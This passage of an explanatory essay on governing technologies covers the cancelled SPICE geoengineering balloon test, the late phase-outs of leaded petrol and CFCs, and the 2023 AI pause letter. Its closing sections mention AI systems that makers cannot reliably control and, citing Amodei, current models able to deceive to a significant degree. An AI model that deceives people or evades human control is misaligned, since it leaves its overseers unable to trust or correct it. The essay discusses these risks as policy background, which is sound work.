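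The panel members also disagreed about what they were judging. One had expected to assess a geoengineering technology but ended up assessing whether a balloon would float. He thought the test would reveal nothing about whether geoengineering was feasible or acceptable, and asked the council to give the panel something meaningful to review next time.

### Objections to the purpose

The public dialogue took place before the panel met. Pidgeon and colleagues ran workshops in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham for 32 people from a cross-section of the population, recruited without any mention of geoengineering. Over a day and a half, participants discussed responses to climate change in general, then learned about the SPICE test and questioned one of its engineers. Almost all were willing to let the test go ahead if it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with putting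 particles into the stratosphere. Some asked why anyone would test a delivery system before knowing whether the technique worked.

Other focus groups set conditions that no single research team could meet. According to *A Sociotechnical Framework for Governing Climate Engineering*, one of the five conditions was confidence that democracy could accommodate the technology at all.

In late September 2011, an international coalition of campaigners wrote to Chris Huhne, the British climate minister, asking him to stop the test. According to Geoengineering Monitor's *SPICE put on ice* (2011), they argued that it would breach a decision under the UN biodiversity convention and weaken Britain's position in climate negotiations. The team had planned to fly the balloon from an air base in Norfolk in mid-October, but the funders postponed the test so that the team could consult interested groups. Scientific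 American reported the new timetable in *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring*.

*Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) describes that consultation, which consisted of 29 interviews, 12 of them with environmental or humanitarian organisations, and a workshop for 15 people. The organisers chose people likely to be critical but constructive, so the results do not represent public opinion. Participants widely agreed that the test posed no direct environmental risk but was still contentious, which one person attributed to its purpose.

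A technology's purpose is often clear from the beginning, so people can object to that purpose without forecasting the technology's effects, and the information problem does not arise. But research governance has few ways to handle such objections. The universities' ethics committees approved SPICE because it was safe and legal, which was what they were there to check.

Researchers can also easily avoid a gate that depends on a project's declared purpose. Stilgoe and colleagues compare SPICE with E-PEACE, an outdoor cloud experiment from around the same time. E-PEACE was clearly relevant to geoengineering, but its researchers did not describe it that way, and it attracted less attention.

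### Why the balloon never flew

The team cancelled the test in mid-May 2012. (Pidgeon and colleagues give the date as June, and Murphy and colleagues as October, but the team's statement and the news coverage are from May.) In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), Watson gave three reasons. First, no international rules existed for such experiments, and he found the test somewhat premature, though many of his colleagues disagreed. Second, someone had applied for a patent on the technology. Third, resolving both issues would take time, and the results would be less useful to the project the later they came, so postponing the test again would amount to cancelling it.

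The patent application covered a device for dispersing solid particles into the stratosphere from a balloon or airship. Cressey reported in *Canceled* that the applicants were Peter Davidson, a consultant who had been a mentor at the sandpit, and Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer in charge of the balloon work. They had applied before anyone proposed SPICE, but the rest of the team learned the details only about a year into the project. Davidson said he had told the council that he might have intellectual property in the area, and The Conversation reported that the funders knew of the potential conflict before they awarded the grant. Nobody accused either man of acting improperly. Hunt said that patents were normal in engineering and that any income would go to climate charities.

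Some engineers found this a strange reason to stop. Stephen Salter (2012), an emeritus professor at Edinburgh, wrote to an online geoengineering group that a patent keeps others from profiting from an idea but not from researching it. He added that the team could have pumped water up to the balloon without spraying any out. That would have answered most questions about hoses, but it would not have addressed objections to the project's purpose.

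Accounts differ on how much the gate contributed to the cancellation. Pidgeon and colleagues attribute the cancellation mainly to the patent. Peter Cox, the climate scientist who directed the sandpit, said that the team had never cleared the gate and that this alone was enough to postpone the test. Hunt also said that the council had not given permission, adding that it was the council's money and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". The council later cited responsible innovation to justify the cancellation, as Murphy and colleagues note, although a year earlier the same idea had appeared in a press release announcing that the test would go ahead.

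These accounts are compatible. The gate gave the council formal grounds for delay, and delay was fatal to the test because the grant was running out. The patent and the lack of international rules made the team unwilling to keep pressing for the test. Without the gate, the balloon could well have flown in October 2011, since the team had a site, a date and ethical approval. But the council might have postponed the test anyway once the campaigners' letter arrived. The gate was therefore a major cause of the delay but only part of the reason for the cancellation, and the panel never refused permission.

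The cancellation did little to slow the wider research. Computer modelling and laboratory work on particles continued, and Hunt's group flew kites to study how wind affects a long string. Hunt said almost all of SPICE was going ahead as normal.

### The four dimensions

Jack Stilgoe, who had led the consultation of interested groups, joined Owen and Macnaghten in drawing a general framework from the episode. Their 2013 paper, *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, proposes four dimensions:

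- *Anticipation* means asking systematically what might happen, including effects nobody intends, without trying to predict the future.
- *Reflexivity* means that researchers and institutions examine their own purposes and assumptions.
- *Inclusion* means bringing in people beyond the usual experts and interest groups, early enough to affect decisions.
- *Responsiveness* is the ability to change a project's shape or direction as people's values become clear and circumstances change.

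Responsiveness connects the framework to pacing. In a companion chapter that Genus and Stirling quote, Owen and colleagues wrote that the process should set the direction of innovation and influence its "trajectory and pace". But the framework has no measure of pace and no rule for deciding when a project is moving too fast. In *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, Stilgoe (2015) prefers to speak of "care" instead of control and favours provisional, revisable rules, which he describes as close to Collingridge's corrigibility.

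In October 2013 the EPSRC adopted a version with four verbs: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Owen reported that the council was more comfortable with these terms and thought they meant the same as the original ones. The policy applied to all the council's researchers, few of whom had helped to write it or knew anything about it.

An obvious weakness in the framework's evidence is that the three people who presented SPICE as the example had all taken part in it. Owen wrote the criteria, Macnaghten chaired the panel and Stilgoe ran the consultation. Murphy and colleagues did their interviews partly because everyone who had analysed the case until then had also been a participant.

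### Evidence beyond SPICE

Erik Fisher, an American science policy researcher, tried something similar on a much smaller scale. In the mid-2000s Fisher joined a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado and regularly asked its researchers what they were deciding, what else they could do and who might be affected. The researchers changed some decisions as a result, including which catalyst to use for making carbon nanotubes and how to dispose of waste. A later programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research, sent doctoral students into about 20 laboratories around the world, typically for twelve weeks, and also recorded changes. In the Dutch process industry, three project leaders who met regularly with a critical outsider considered a wider range of issues early in their projects.

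This is better evidence than a survey of attitudes, because the visitors recorded decisions as researchers made them. But the visitor who recorded a change had usually prompted it too, which makes it easy to overstate the effect. Most of the changes concerned materials, safety and the design of experiments. They made the research somewhat better but didn't affect whether it happened or how quickly.

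The European Union tried the idea on the largest scale. From 2014 to 2020, its Horizon 2020 programme, worth nearly €80 billion, promoted "responsible research and innovation" under six headings: public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access, ethics and governance. None of the six deals with the speed of research. A dedicated programme called Science with and for Society received about €460 million, or 0.6% of the total. In a 2020 evaluation in *Science*, Novitzky and colleagues found that projects did not consistently integrate elements such as ethics and public engagement. The EU's next research programme had no dedicated funding line for these elements.

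Genus and Stirling's explanation is that European policy treated innovation as good in general and aimed to increase it to catch up with economic rivals, so officials had little reason to slow anything down. Officials started from technologies already under development and looked for social problems those technologies might solve, rather than starting from the problems.

Harvard's SCoPEx, another geoengineering project, planned to release up to two kilograms of chalk-like particles from a balloon 20 kilometres up and measure how they behaved. In 2021 the team wanted to test the equipment in northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected. The project's independent advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard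 ended the project in 2024. As with SPICE, people objected to what an almost harmless flight might lead to, and a postponement became permanent. Unlike the SPICE panel, Harvard's committee gave a clear recommendation, though only after the team had chosen a site.

The research later resumed in Britain with much more money. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a newer public funder, announced about £57 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate, including five possible outdoor experiments. One grant went to Hunt's group at Cambridge, to carry mineral samples into the stratosphere by balloon and bring them back without releasing any. The agency said it would require environmental assessments and local consultation before any outdoor test, conditions similar to those the SPICE panel set. This was 13 years after the SPICE cancellation, but it is hard to say how much of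 the gap responsible innovation caused. Many climate scientists had doubts of their own about geoengineering, and few funders wanted to pay for it.

Public opinion seems to have changed little since then, though the evidence comes from small dialogues. Noble (2026), in *Broad support for SRM research within bounds, report finds*, describes a dialogue on solar radiation modification (SRM), another name for solar geoengineering. In it, 52 people spent 17 hours with 19 specialists, some of them publicly opposed to SRM research. The participants broadly supported research as long as it was strictly governed and did not distract from cutting emissions. According to UKRI's *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research*, an independent group oversaw the process to keep the evidence balanced.

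### Whether it changes anything important

The main criticism of responsible innovation is that it makes only small changes to projects. Genus and Stirling argue that its users tend to ask how to carry out a line of development that powerful interests have already chosen, not which line to choose. They also find that it makes little explicit provision for power, so, like constructive technology assessment, it does not oblige a powerful participant to change course. The laboratory studies and Horizon 2020 both fit this description fairly well.

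Supporters share some of this worry. Owen and colleagues warned in 2012 that the European version might become "a new label for business-as-usual". Supporters reply that the approach, done properly, questions the purpose of research. They can point to SPICE, where campaigners and members of the public asked what the test was for and the funder delayed it. Stilgoe adds that small experiments matter because they shape which technologies people consider possible, so changing one may have larger effects later. Murphy and colleagues suggest that universities could set up permanent units for the work, since a fresh exercise for each project may leave the institution unchanged.

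The reply is convincing for a publicly funded project whose backers are willing to say no. It is a much weaker answer to the point about competition. SPICE had no rival about to launch a similar balloon, so Britain lost very little by waiting. Even so, Hunt was already arguing that geoengineering would be cheap enough for some country to try it without international agreement, and that researchers ought to act before that happened. The council would have found this argument much harder to resist if a competitor had been close.

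### Responsible innovation in AI

Leading AI companies do not depend on research grants, but some have set themselves a kind of stage gate by promising to stop at capability thresholds. Other recent work has tried to influence how their staff think. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026), for example, draws lessons from 70 "moral imagination" workshops.

*Design Concept* (2026) proposes exercises to help technology workers reflect on the geopolitical effects of what they build, a subject that responsible innovation rarely covers. The exercises are only a proposal so far, and the paper acknowledges that reflection alone cannot guarantee better results. Reflection might still affect the pace of AI development, since workers who accept that their country is in a race have a ready reason not to slow down.

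People who work on responsible AI differ in how much they question their own assumptions. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) distinguishes reflection within a professional framework, such as checking whether data are reliable, from reflection on the framework itself. The second kind was most visible among people who had moved between settings, such as academia and law enforcement, or who had long contact with people their systems affected. One participant admitted to "a lot of blind spots" after a career in commercial technology. This suggests that hiring may encourage reflexivity as much as training does. To learn whether reflexivity affects the pace of AI development, researchers would have to repeat Fisher's method where AI companies decide when to train and release models, and record which decisions changed.

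*Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative, is the most direct assessment of these frameworks under rapid AI progress. An OpenAI research tool drafted it, and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, reviewed and edited it. It is better read as an argument Maynard was willing to publish than as new research. It tests the frameworks against *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves while companies and countries race.

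Maynard's report concludes that responsible innovation is "insufficient alone". Responsible innovation methods rely on people having time to think and being willing to share information, but in the scenario capabilities jump every month and laboratories keep their breakthroughs secret. The report also cites real events, including technology companies cutting their ethics teams and the US government revoking an order in early 2025 that had made developers share safety test results. It suggests adding measures such as international limits on computing power, licences for large training runs and an inspection agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

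SPICE partly supports the concern about speed. Eleven months passed between the panel's meeting and the cancellation, and in the scenario an AI model would be obsolete long before then. But much of the delay occurred because the verdict was ambiguous and the panel never met again, so a better-run stage gate could be much faster. Secrecy would be harder to overcome, because neither a panel nor a public dialogue can examine a project that its developers will not describe. The SPICE team answered the panel's questions because the council controlled its funding, while a company that funds its own training runs can decline to answer unless a law requires it to.

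## Controlling leaded petrol and CFCs after they were in wide use

The SPICE balloon had no customers, so its funder could hold it back with little disruption. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, developed both leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that once cooled refrigerators and propelled spray cans. Both products were in use across the industrial world before governments made any lasting attempt to restrict them. Whole industries had adjusted to them by then, which is what Collingridge meant by entrenchment. Governments still ended almost all use of CFCs and all sales of leaded petrol for road cars, so the two products are a good test of the power problem.

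### The warnings of the 1920s

In a petrol engine, some of the fuel can explode before the flame from the spark reaches it. This "knock" wastes power and can damage the engine. In December 1921 Midgley's laboratory found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon prevented knock. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and the next year General Motors and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Corporation to market it.

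Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) lists private warnings to General Motors from scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger in 1922, Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". In October 1924 workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery began to hallucinate, and five died within days. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

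The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, which Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes as a one-day trial. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He was describing the dilemma of control, which Collingridge published 55 years later. Industry speakers replied that the deaths had occurred in factories and that nobody had shown any harm to the public.

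A committee of experts then examined 252 people over seven months and found "no good grounds" for a ban. Its members warned that wider use and longer exposure might reveal harm they had not found, and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not, and sales resumed.

The companies also claimed that they had no alternative. Kovarik shows that this was false. Oil companies already sold petrol blended with benzene or alcohol, and Midgley had driven a car on a 30% alcohol blend in 1921. The alternatives may have cost more than lead. Midgley put the cost of alcohol from farm waste at $2 a gallon, though the Ford Motor Company reported 10 to 20 cents for alcohol. The lead needed to treat a gallon of petrol cost a penny. But switching in 1925 would have affected few engines, because almost none yet depended on lead.

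### One expert and forty years of use

For the next four decades, most research on lead and health came from Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's medical director, who also headed a university laboratory that the industry had paid for. He held that people absorb lead naturally, that their bodies can cope with it, and that it does no harm below a threshold. He put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, far above ordinary levels.

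Kehoe's early evidence came from comparing workers who handled the lead additive with others in the same plant. Both groups excreted lead, so he concluded that some lead in the body was normal and harmless. Critics pointed out that the second group had been exposed too. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them as well, but their food and utensils also contained lead, so the results showed that lead was common without showing that it was safe.

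Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge called the domination of a field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem". It undermines the assumption that knowledge grows as a technology matures. Millions of people breathed lead for forty years without the evidence becoming much clearer, because hardly any independent researchers were looking for it.

The challenge came from an outsider, the geochemist Clair Patterson, who needed lead-free samples to measure the age of the Earth and found lead contamination everywhere. In a 1965 paper, he argued that typical lead levels were far above natural ones. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

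Scientists were still arguing over the evidence in 1979. In a doctoral thesis that Collingridge supervised, *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, McEvoy (1979) called most of the evidence of harm at everyday exposures barely circumstantial. He recommended thinking of lead control as insurance for which a government could calculate the premium but not the value of the damage it would prevent. Leaded petrol was entrenched by then, so governments faced the information problem and the power problem at the same time.

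### How engines came to need lead

Collingridge took lead additives as his case in a 1979 paper, *The Entrenchment of Technology*. Engines and refineries had adjusted to the additive, so removing it meant changing them too. McEvoy's thesis explains the engineering. A fuel's octane number measures its resistance to knock, and lead was the cheapest way to raise it. The dependence then grew in a loop:

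1. Refiners used lead to sell petrol with a higher octane number.
2. Engine designers responded by compressing the fuel more before ignition, which made engines more efficient.
3. The new engines knocked on ordinary petrol, so drivers needed fuel with a still higher octane number.
4. Refiners supplied it by adding lead.

Raising an engine's compression ratio from 7:1 to 9.5:1 improved its efficiency by about 10% but required fuel rated roughly ten octane units higher. By the late 1970s European refineries normally produced premium petrol rated 93 to 95 before adding lead, which raised it to the 99 that many cars needed. Refiners could have reached 99 without lead, but only by using more crude oil and, in many cases, building new plant. Lead also protected the valve seats in older engines, which could wear out quickly on unleaded fuel.

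McEvoy thought removing all the lead at once might be catastrophic for road transport. But valve seats needed only about a third of the maximum lead British rules allowed, and manufacturers could fit tougher seats to new cars. A government could therefore cut lead in stages as people replaced their cars.

### Removing the lead

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut three exhaust pollutants by 90%, but lead was not one of them. General Motors planned to comply by fitting catalytic converters, which use platinum to clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the platinum, so the company now needed unleaded petrol. The car industry had helped to entrench lead, but General Motors no longer profited from the additive because it had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962.

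In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued two sets of rules. One required unleaded petrol to be on general sale by July 1974, to protect catalytic converters. The other, meant to protect health, required the average lead content of all petrol to fall from 2.2 grams a gallon to 0.5 by 1979. Ethyl and DuPont, the main US manufacturers of the lead additive, sued to block the health rules. A panel of appeal judges struck them down in 1974, but the full court restored them in 1976, ruling that the EPA could act before it had proof of actual harm.

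The EPA estimated that the lead reductions would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while an industry advertisement put the waste at a million. To lower the cost, the EPA later let refineries that could remove lead cheaply sell credits to those that could not.

Old cars slowed the switch to unleaded petrol. In 1985, ten years after converters became common on new models, 40% of the petrol sold in the United States was still leaded. The EPA tightened the limit on lead to 0.1 grams a gallon in 1986, and a ban on sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles followed in 1996. Young children's average blood lead fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans during this period, so the reduction in leaded petrol was not the only cause of the fall.

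Most of Europe had stopped selling leaded petrol by about 2000, but almost all low- and middle-income countries were still using it in 2002. The delay is hard to blame on engineering, because the World Bank had found in 1996 that alternatives were commercially available. It had also found that savings in health care would be more than ten times the cost of switching. Innospec, a manufacturer of the lead additive with a plant in England, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed Indonesian officials to keep their country buying the additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road cars, stopped in July 2021.

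### The cost of the delay

Lead emissions from American cars peaked in the 1970s at about 200,000 tonnes a year. In 1979 Herbert Needleman published a study that compared the lead in children's milk teeth with their test results. Sutton reports in *Chemistry World* that average IQ was four points lower in the more exposed children, while the history Needleman later wrote with Gee puts the difference at five. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data, but official reviews cleared him, and studies in other countries found similar effects.

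Even a five-point drop in IQ matters across a population. If everyone's score fell by five points, the share of people below 70 would rise from about 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 would fall from 2.3% to about 1%.

*Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. People born in the late 1960s lost nearly six. The study had to infer early blood lead levels from petrol consumption. It also counts lead from other sources, so it overstates the effect of petrol alone, but it leaves out heart disease, which may be the larger harm. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out of leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year, but this figure is extrapolated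 from countries with better data and is probably reliable only as an order of magnitude.

### CFCs and the spray can

CFCs replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. They were so stable that they seemed harmless, and manufacturers also used them to make foam and clean electronics. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that this stability made them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Each chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction, and can then react with more ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

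Many American consumers stopped buying CFC sprays even though nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, and some manufacturers switched before the law required it. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The change was easy because spray deodorant works just as well with butane or a hand pump, and butane was cheaper.

Refrigeration, foam and solvents were harder to change. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it maintained that no such evidence existed. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, found that they would cost several times as much, and dropped most of the work when new regulation began to look unlikely. The scientific case also seemed to weaken as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss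 from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. By 1987, growth in other uses had brought production of the two main CFCs back to roughly its 1974 level.

### The Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". In August and September 1987, scientists used aircraft measurements to confirm that chlorine was the cause. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the researchers had published their results.

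The protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by 1998. This was too little, since the EPA had calculated that just stopping CFCs from building up in the atmosphere would take a cut of about 85%. But the negotiators had expected to revise the treaty, and in 1990 its members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

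World use of CFCs, weighted by their effect on ozone, fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001, and was close to zero by 2010. Several features of the industry and the treaty made this possible:

- *Few producers.* A small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could control the factories without having to police millions of users.
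- *Substitutes that producers could sell.* CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and it had the expertise to make their replacements. Once limits looked likely, the higher price of substitutes became a business opportunity. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses outside Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.
- *Trade measures.* Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later products containing them. A country that stayed out would lose export markets, and factories gained little by moving there.
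- *Expert panels.* Scientists reported regularly on the ozone layer, while engineers, many from the industries concerned, reported on which uses had workable substitutes.
- *Revision without renegotiation.* Members could tighten limits on a chemical already under control by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone. Adding a new chemical still required countries to ratify an amendment.

In 1990 richer countries also agreed to pay poorer ones' extra costs, starting with a fund of $160 million and promising $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. Both soon did, but they also faced the threat of trade restrictions, so it is hard to say whether the money or the threat persuaded them.

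The treaty also suited its most powerful supporter, the United States, which had a better reason to act alone than large countries have on most international problems. The EPA estimated that controls would cost the country about $21 billion by 2075 and prevent damage worth far more, mainly from skin cancer, even if other countries did nothing.

Monitoring later revealed a violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, by around 13,000 tonnes a year, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

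### Which kinds of entrenchment give way

Both histories contradict the strongest version of the power problem, which holds that late control is impossible. They also show that the difficulty of late control depends on what has become entrenched.

| What had become entrenched | Example | What loosened it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A replaceable ingredient | CFCs in spray cans | Cheap substitutes and worried consumers | About four years from the first warning to the US ban |
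| Long-lived equipment | Cars built for leaded petrol | New models, while owners kept using the old ones | About twenty years in the United States |
| Factories with other products to sell | DuPont's CFC business | Binding limits and a market for substitutes | About eight years from the treaty to the end of production in industrial countries |
| Control of the evidence | Kehoe's research on lead | Outside scientists and public money | About forty years |
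| A firm dependent on one product | Sales of lead additives in poorer countries | Government bans and an international campaign | Until 2021 |

Existing equipment was the most predictable obstacle, because it wears out and a regulator who controls what people buy next can wait for the rest to disappear. Firms opposed controls for longer where they had no replacement to sell. Needleman recalled an employee of DuPont, which made both lead additives and CFCs, telling him over dinner that the company would not spend $100 million developing a safer petrol additive because it expected petrol sales to level off. This is only his memory of a conversation after a good deal of wine, but it fits the company's behaviour. DuPont invested seriously in replacements for CFCs once it could expect regulation to create a market for them.

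The two cases also fit poorly with Parson's conclusion, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts delay better than a new technology does. Lead had been known to be poisonous since ancient times, yet US regulators took fifty years to act on leaded petrol. The way CFCs destroy ozone was a complete surprise, yet governments signed a treaty thirteen years after its discovery. Parson's conclusion could still hold if lead's effects at low doses count as a new mechanism, but independent scientists seem to explain more of the difference in delay. Molina and Rowland did not depend on the CFC industry for research money, and others could check their chemistry, whereas for decades almost nobody was in a position to check Kehoe's work on lead.

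Late control could also create a new problem. Many replacements for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to reduce those as well.

### Damage that cannot be undone

Late control works only if people can bear or repair the damage done in the meantime. Lead permanently impaired the abilities of the children it affected. Societies survived this because the harm was spread thinly across the population and phasing out the additive spared later generations most of it.

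The ozone layer can recover, but slowly, because one of the two main CFCs stays in the atmosphere for about a century on average. About 60% of the amount present when production stopped will remain fifty years later. A UN assessment in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) modelled continued growth in CFC production of 3% a year and found that two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

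CFCs were controlled in time partly by luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He argued that if manufacturers had used bromine instead, a worldwide ozone hole might have opened in the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause.

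## The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement

Governments took decades to permanently restrict leaded petrol and CFCs, but campaigners tried to act on AI much sooner. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks from technology, was dated 22 March 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable AI model on the market, eight days earlier. No major developer paused. In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence with no end date.

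### What the letter asked for

The 2023 pause letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers could not arrange the pause quickly. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

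The signatories of the 2023 letter argued that AI was starting to compete with people at general tasks, while laboratories raced to build systems that even their makers could not "understand, predict, or reliably control". They feared propaganda, lost jobs and eventually a loss of human control, and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". They cited OpenAI, which had written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", and replied that the time for this kind of pacing had come.

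During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The letter also listed what governments should set up, including AI regulators, a system for tracking large pools of computing power, liability rules and public funding for safety research.

Fortune (2023) reported that the pause letter had more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text with advice from experts such as AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Pranksters added some false names early on. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

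Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5 but was still building on GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July. Several developers were training their next generation of models during the six months, but none had released a model clearly better than GPT-4 by the end, so outsiders might have thought that developers had paused. A pause on training therefore needs some way to check what happens inside laboratories.

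### Which half of the dilemma defeated it

By Collingridge's reasoning, control should have been easy at this stage, because the technology had little of the entrenchment that protected leaded petrol. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had been public for less than four months, and hardly any organisation depended on GPT-4. The institute pointed out that only "a very small pool of actors" could train anything larger.

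The information problem was severe because the worst harms in the letter were predictions, and nobody could show that the next model would cause them. Nobody could say exactly what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, either. The institute suggested using training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, but this soon became a poor proxy for capability. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was much better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, reports that it used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit set at GPT-4's compute would therefore have allowed it.

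Ignorance alone doesn't explain the failure. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 also knew very little about its dangers, but some of them were stopping their own experiments. The institute cited their Asilomar conference as a precedent, but most people who signed its letter had no large training run to stop. The companies that did were competing with one another and spending private money, so no funder could hold them back the way a research council held back the SPICE balloon.

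The voluntary pause and the government moratorium therefore probably failed for different reasons. Rivalry was enough to prevent the voluntary pause, even though few people yet depended on the product. Governments could have legislated, but they had no demonstrated harm to justify stopping a promising industry, so the information problem explains their inaction better than entrenchment does.

### Rivals, hardware and present harms

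Critics said that competitors, especially in China, would carry on. The institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That was plausible in 2023, but a pause short enough to keep rivals from catching up may not achieve much. The US lead has also narrowed since then, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

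Another objection was that hardware would accumulate during a pause because chip factories would keep running. Developers could then train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended, and capability would jump. The size of the jump depends mainly on the length of the pause. If the compute available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, roughly the trend at the time, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective every year, then effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

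| Length of pause | Growth in compute alone | Growth including better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 times | 3.5 times |
| Two years | 16 times | 144 times |
| Five years | About 1,000 times | About 250,000 times |

GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, so doubling GPT-4's compute would have been a modest step. The objection is therefore weak against a six-month pause, but serious against one that lasts for years and then ends all at once. Even for a long pause, these figures are upper limits, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, and researchers improve algorithms partly through large experiments.

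At worst, developers would catch up only to the level they would have reached without a pause. But people would lose the intermediate models, each of which would have given them a chance to find problems before the next. Governments could avoid this by raising the limit in stages, or by controlling chips and research into algorithms as well as training, as Scher and colleagues propose.

Other critics, including Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, thought the letter distracted attention from harm AI was already doing. Their paper on the dangers of large language models is the first source the letter cites. They wanted governments to deal with exploited workers, copied data and the concentration of power rather than imagined future minds. The institute answered that it cared about both and had backed laws against discrimination and misinformation. But the critics were right that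 the pause itself would not have addressed existing harm, because it would have left every existing product on the market. Only the letter's other proposals, such as liability rules, dealt with harm from those products.

### What anyone would have done with the time

The hardest objection to answer was that nobody had a good use for a six-month pause. The institute wanted safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but nobody knew how to write them. The institute conceded that the wider institutional work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped a pause would build political will.

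In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown but agreed with critics of the 2023 letter. He wrote that its proposal "made little sense back then" because models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about alignment, or getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

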